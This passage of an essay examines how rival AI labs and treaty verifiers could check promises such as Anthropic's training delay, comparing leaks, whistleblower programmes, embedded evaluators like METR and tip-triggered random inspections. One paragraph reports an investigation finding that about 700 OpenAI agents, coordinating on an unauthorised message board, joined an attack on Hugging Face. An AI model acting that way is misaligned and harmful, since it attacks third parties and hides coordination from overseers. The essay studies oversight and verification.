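| Meaning of "nothing found" | Compliance or successful secrecy | Evidence of compliance, if the search was thorough |
| Who judges | Each rival for itself | Someone the parties chose in advance |
| What can come out | Anything an insider happens to know | Mainly what the agreement lets inspectors examine |
| What it requires | No agreement | Consent, money and inspectors whom all sides trust |

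Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a country's failure to cooperate with inspectors can count as a sign that it has broken the rules. Nobody can infer the same about an AI lab from an engineer's silence, because her contract requires her to stay silent.

But inspectors can be fooled. Without Pasechnik's information, the visitors to Soviet laboratories in 1991 might have gone home satisfied.

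### Insiders in proposals for AI treaties

Researchers who design AI treaties usually treat insiders as one safeguard among several. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification for rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. One layer is security features inside the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, such as taps on the data passing between them and sensors that measure power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so a trick that defeats one shouldn't defeat the rest.

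Governments could soon start using the layers that rely on people. A whistleblower programme, for example, needs no new technology. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the hardware needed for other layers, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around it until there is substantial progress.

They deliberately limit whistleblowing to private reports by staff on matters that the agreement covers. An engineer could tell the verifiers that a data centre was running an undeclared job, but the programme would not allow her to publish the model's design. These limits should make the programme easier for a government or company to accept.

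Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. They have a similar doubt about interviews, which fail if accomplices can lie without getting caught. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include protections for whistleblowers, and all five also include challenge inspections, which are prompted by a suspected violation. Two of the eight would monitor where AI researchers work, much as Rotblat wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues.

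In their comparison, whistleblowers are particularly helpful for finding chips hidden from inspectors. This is a large task. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for big sites, has located the buildings that house just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

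Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Whistleblowers might expose these smaller sites, though the sites also employ fewer potential informants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will become unworkable before the other parts of a treaty do.

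Companies are easier to check than states in one way, which is that a lab has less need for a hidden data centre. It can run a forbidden project on chips it already owns or rents and call the project something else. Inspectors would then mainly need to work out what known data centres are doing. They could attempt this from usage records, and an insider could tell them which records to distrust.

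Companies have no intelligence agencies, and a lab that hacked or bugged a rival would be committing a crime, so labs would need a government's help to gather intelligence on each other. They could still agree to interviews and a whistleblower programme, but each lab would have to give the verifiers access to its staff and promise not to punish employees for answering questions.

### Checking Anthropic's six-week delay

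A recent delay at Anthropic is a small real-life test of whether insiders can replace inspection. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if necessary. He said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's rivals would clearly like to know whether the delay is real, but they have no right to check because Anthropic made no agreement with them.

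Outsiders could learn quite a lot from staff. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to other work, including alignment. People notice when that many colleagues change roles. A rival that hired someone from Anthropic in December could find out whether the move had happened, and anyone on the pretraining team would know if a major run had already begun. To fake the delay, Anthropic would have to deceive most of its engineers or rely on them to keep quiet about a public lie. Any of them might be able to report that lie as securities fraud, now that the company has listed its shares.

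Staff would find other questions much harder to answer, such as whether the run would really have started in November. Training runs can be delayed because chips arrive late or an experiment fails. A company could present an ordinary delay as a safety measure, and perhaps only a few planners would know the difference.

Another question is what counts as pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from Amodei's essay that gives no size above which a run would break the promise. Two engineers who saw the same large experiment in December could honestly disagree about whether it was part of the next model.

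Six weeks of silence from insiders is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. By the rough estimate based on the OpenAI hack, a secret known to 500 people has only about an 8% chance of coming out in that time.

To check the delay properly, an auditor would need:

- planning documents, written before the decision, that give a November start date;
- a full list of the chips Anthropic owns or rents, with a record of the large jobs they ran between November and January;
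- enough detail about those jobs to tell pretraining apart from other work;
- the standards of security and alignment that Anthropic wants to reach before it starts, and its evidence for having reached them.

Without the standards, outsiders could confirm that the company waited but not that it used the time well. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it treats compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so it is unlikely to publish the job records. An auditor could read the records in confidence and publish a short answer.

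Insiders might find it easier to check another of Amodei's promises. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before it uses that model for research on improving capabilities. Many researchers would presumably know when they first got access to the new model. If a few of them also knew when training had ended, they could spot a violation by comparing the two dates.

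### What outside evaluators can see now

Anthropic has already invited in evaluators who might be able to check such promises. In September 2026 it announced that they would have access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). They could watch models in training, follow decisions and talk directly to staff, and their tasks would include verifying Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

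Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It is also paying Accenture itself, although it thinks pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A rival might reasonably wonder how hard Accenture would look for a breach that could embarrass such a large client.

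In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices but kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how useful this sort of access can be, and how much a lab can still hold back. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A leaker could have said that staff were worried about the threshold, but METR could compare the threshold with the evidence and publish its disagreement under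 its own name.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

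OpenAI allowed a shorter investigation after the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment, and reported their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An engineer could not have given a reporter figures like these without handing over a huge amount of data.

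But OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. The investigators concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to fix the problem were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the investigation's general scope and terms.

METR had said in July that a full investigation should ask whether the agents had tried to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, although a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

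Access also varies greatly between companies. METR's list of its work in 2026 includes several reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI but none of Google, Meta or xAI. If all five agreed to pause, rivals would have to rely on rumours or other evaluators to check on Google, Meta and xAI.

The White House accord of September 2026 could narrow this gap. Signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, it covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

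The companies also gave themselves until 31 January to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor might have no agreed standard to apply for the first few weeks. None of the published deadlines requires auditors to tell the other signatories what they find, so a lab could pass or fail its audit without its rivals knowing. Koch and his co-writers object more generally that a company under a voluntary regime shares only what it wants to.

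### What can go wrong with leaks

In November 2023, the week Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, Reuters reported that several researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought the project, called Q*, might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The model could reportedly solve maths problems at the level of a primary-school pupil. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received one.

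Altman later called the leak unfortunate, which more or less confirmed that the Q* project existed, and press reports linked it to the work that became OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But outsiders had no good way to separate the real advance from the alarming story around it. If the labs had been observing a pause, each would have had to decide within days whether OpenAI had broken it. An inspector could have asked to see the letter and the records of the project's training runs.

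The reports also gave other labs a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but disaster becomes more likely if the winner has taken too few. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. Roughly, this is because a team that knows it is just behind can see that skipping a few precautions might put it in front.

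Their model doesn't include a pause, so it doesn't imply that rivals should avoid finding out whether everyone is keeping one. News that a competitor has stopped training is a reason to slow down. But leakers seldom disclose only that. The Astra story revealed to OpenAI's rivals which technique to copy, and news of Q* led researchers elsewhere to guess how it worked. An inspector could report whether a lab had kept its promise without revealing anything that would help its competitors.

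Inspection also carries security risks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country, and that often no arrangement does both. They find this trade-off in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

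AI labs have a similar problem, though they worry about theft rather than invasion. Evaluators who know the secrets of several labs would be an obvious target for spies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The conflict is milder for a promise to pause large training runs than for a promise to ban a design such as recurrent depth, which an inspector could check only by examining the architecture. Leaks work poorly for both promises, because the lab can't control what gets out and its rivals may still not get a clear answer.

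### Letting a tip trigger an inspection

Labs could combine the two methods by letting an insider's tip trigger an inspection. No lab is known to have agreed to this, but it could work as follows:

1. The labs appoint an inspector and pay her from a common fund.
2. Any employee or contractor may tell her in confidence that a forbidden run exists, where it is and roughly when it began. The labs promise not to punish or sue anyone for this.
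3. She can examine the lab's chip records and interview staff within a few days. If the lab refuses, that counts as a breach.
4. She tells the other labs whether she found a breach, found none or couldn't decide. The accused lab can't redact this answer.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is cheating on a pause. If the lab is cheating, there is a 50% chance that someone sends a tip within six months. If it isn't, there is still a 10% chance of a mistaken or malicious tip. A tip would raise the rival's estimate to 56%, which is an awkward basis for any decision. If inspectors could check the tip, the insider wouldn't have to smuggle out documents to be believed, and a mistaken tip would cause a few days of inconvenience instead of ending the pause.

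Now suppose an inspection finds 90% of real breaches and wrongly reports a breach 1% of the time. If the inspector reports a breach, the chance that the lab is cheating rises to 99%. If she finds none, it falls to 11%. An honest lab would then be more trusted than it was before the tip.

The inspector should also visit at random. If she came only after a tip, the lab's managers would know that someone had talked and start looking for the source. If she makes ten random visits a year and a tip adds one more, they can't tell which visit the tip prompted.

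Random visits would also help with projects that few people know about. With 20 insiders, the rough estimate from the hack gives a 1.5% chance of exposure within six months. The inspector would make about five visits in that time, and if each had a 50% chance of finding the run, she would find it 97% of the time. That figure is too optimistic, because a trick that fooled her once might fool her again, but even one such visit would be far more likely to expose the run than six months of waiting for a leak.

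A lab would have to trust the inspector with its chip records, and competitors might send false tips to disrupt its work. It would be better for the agreement to limit how long each inspection lasts than how many a lab faces in a year, because a lab that had reached its yearly limit would know it was safe from inspection until the next year.

Anthropic could try part of this on its own. METR's staff already work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic's engineers can talk to them. Anthropic would have to promise not to punish anyone for telling METR about a run that breaks a public commitment, and give up its right to redact METR's answer on whether it kept its commitments.
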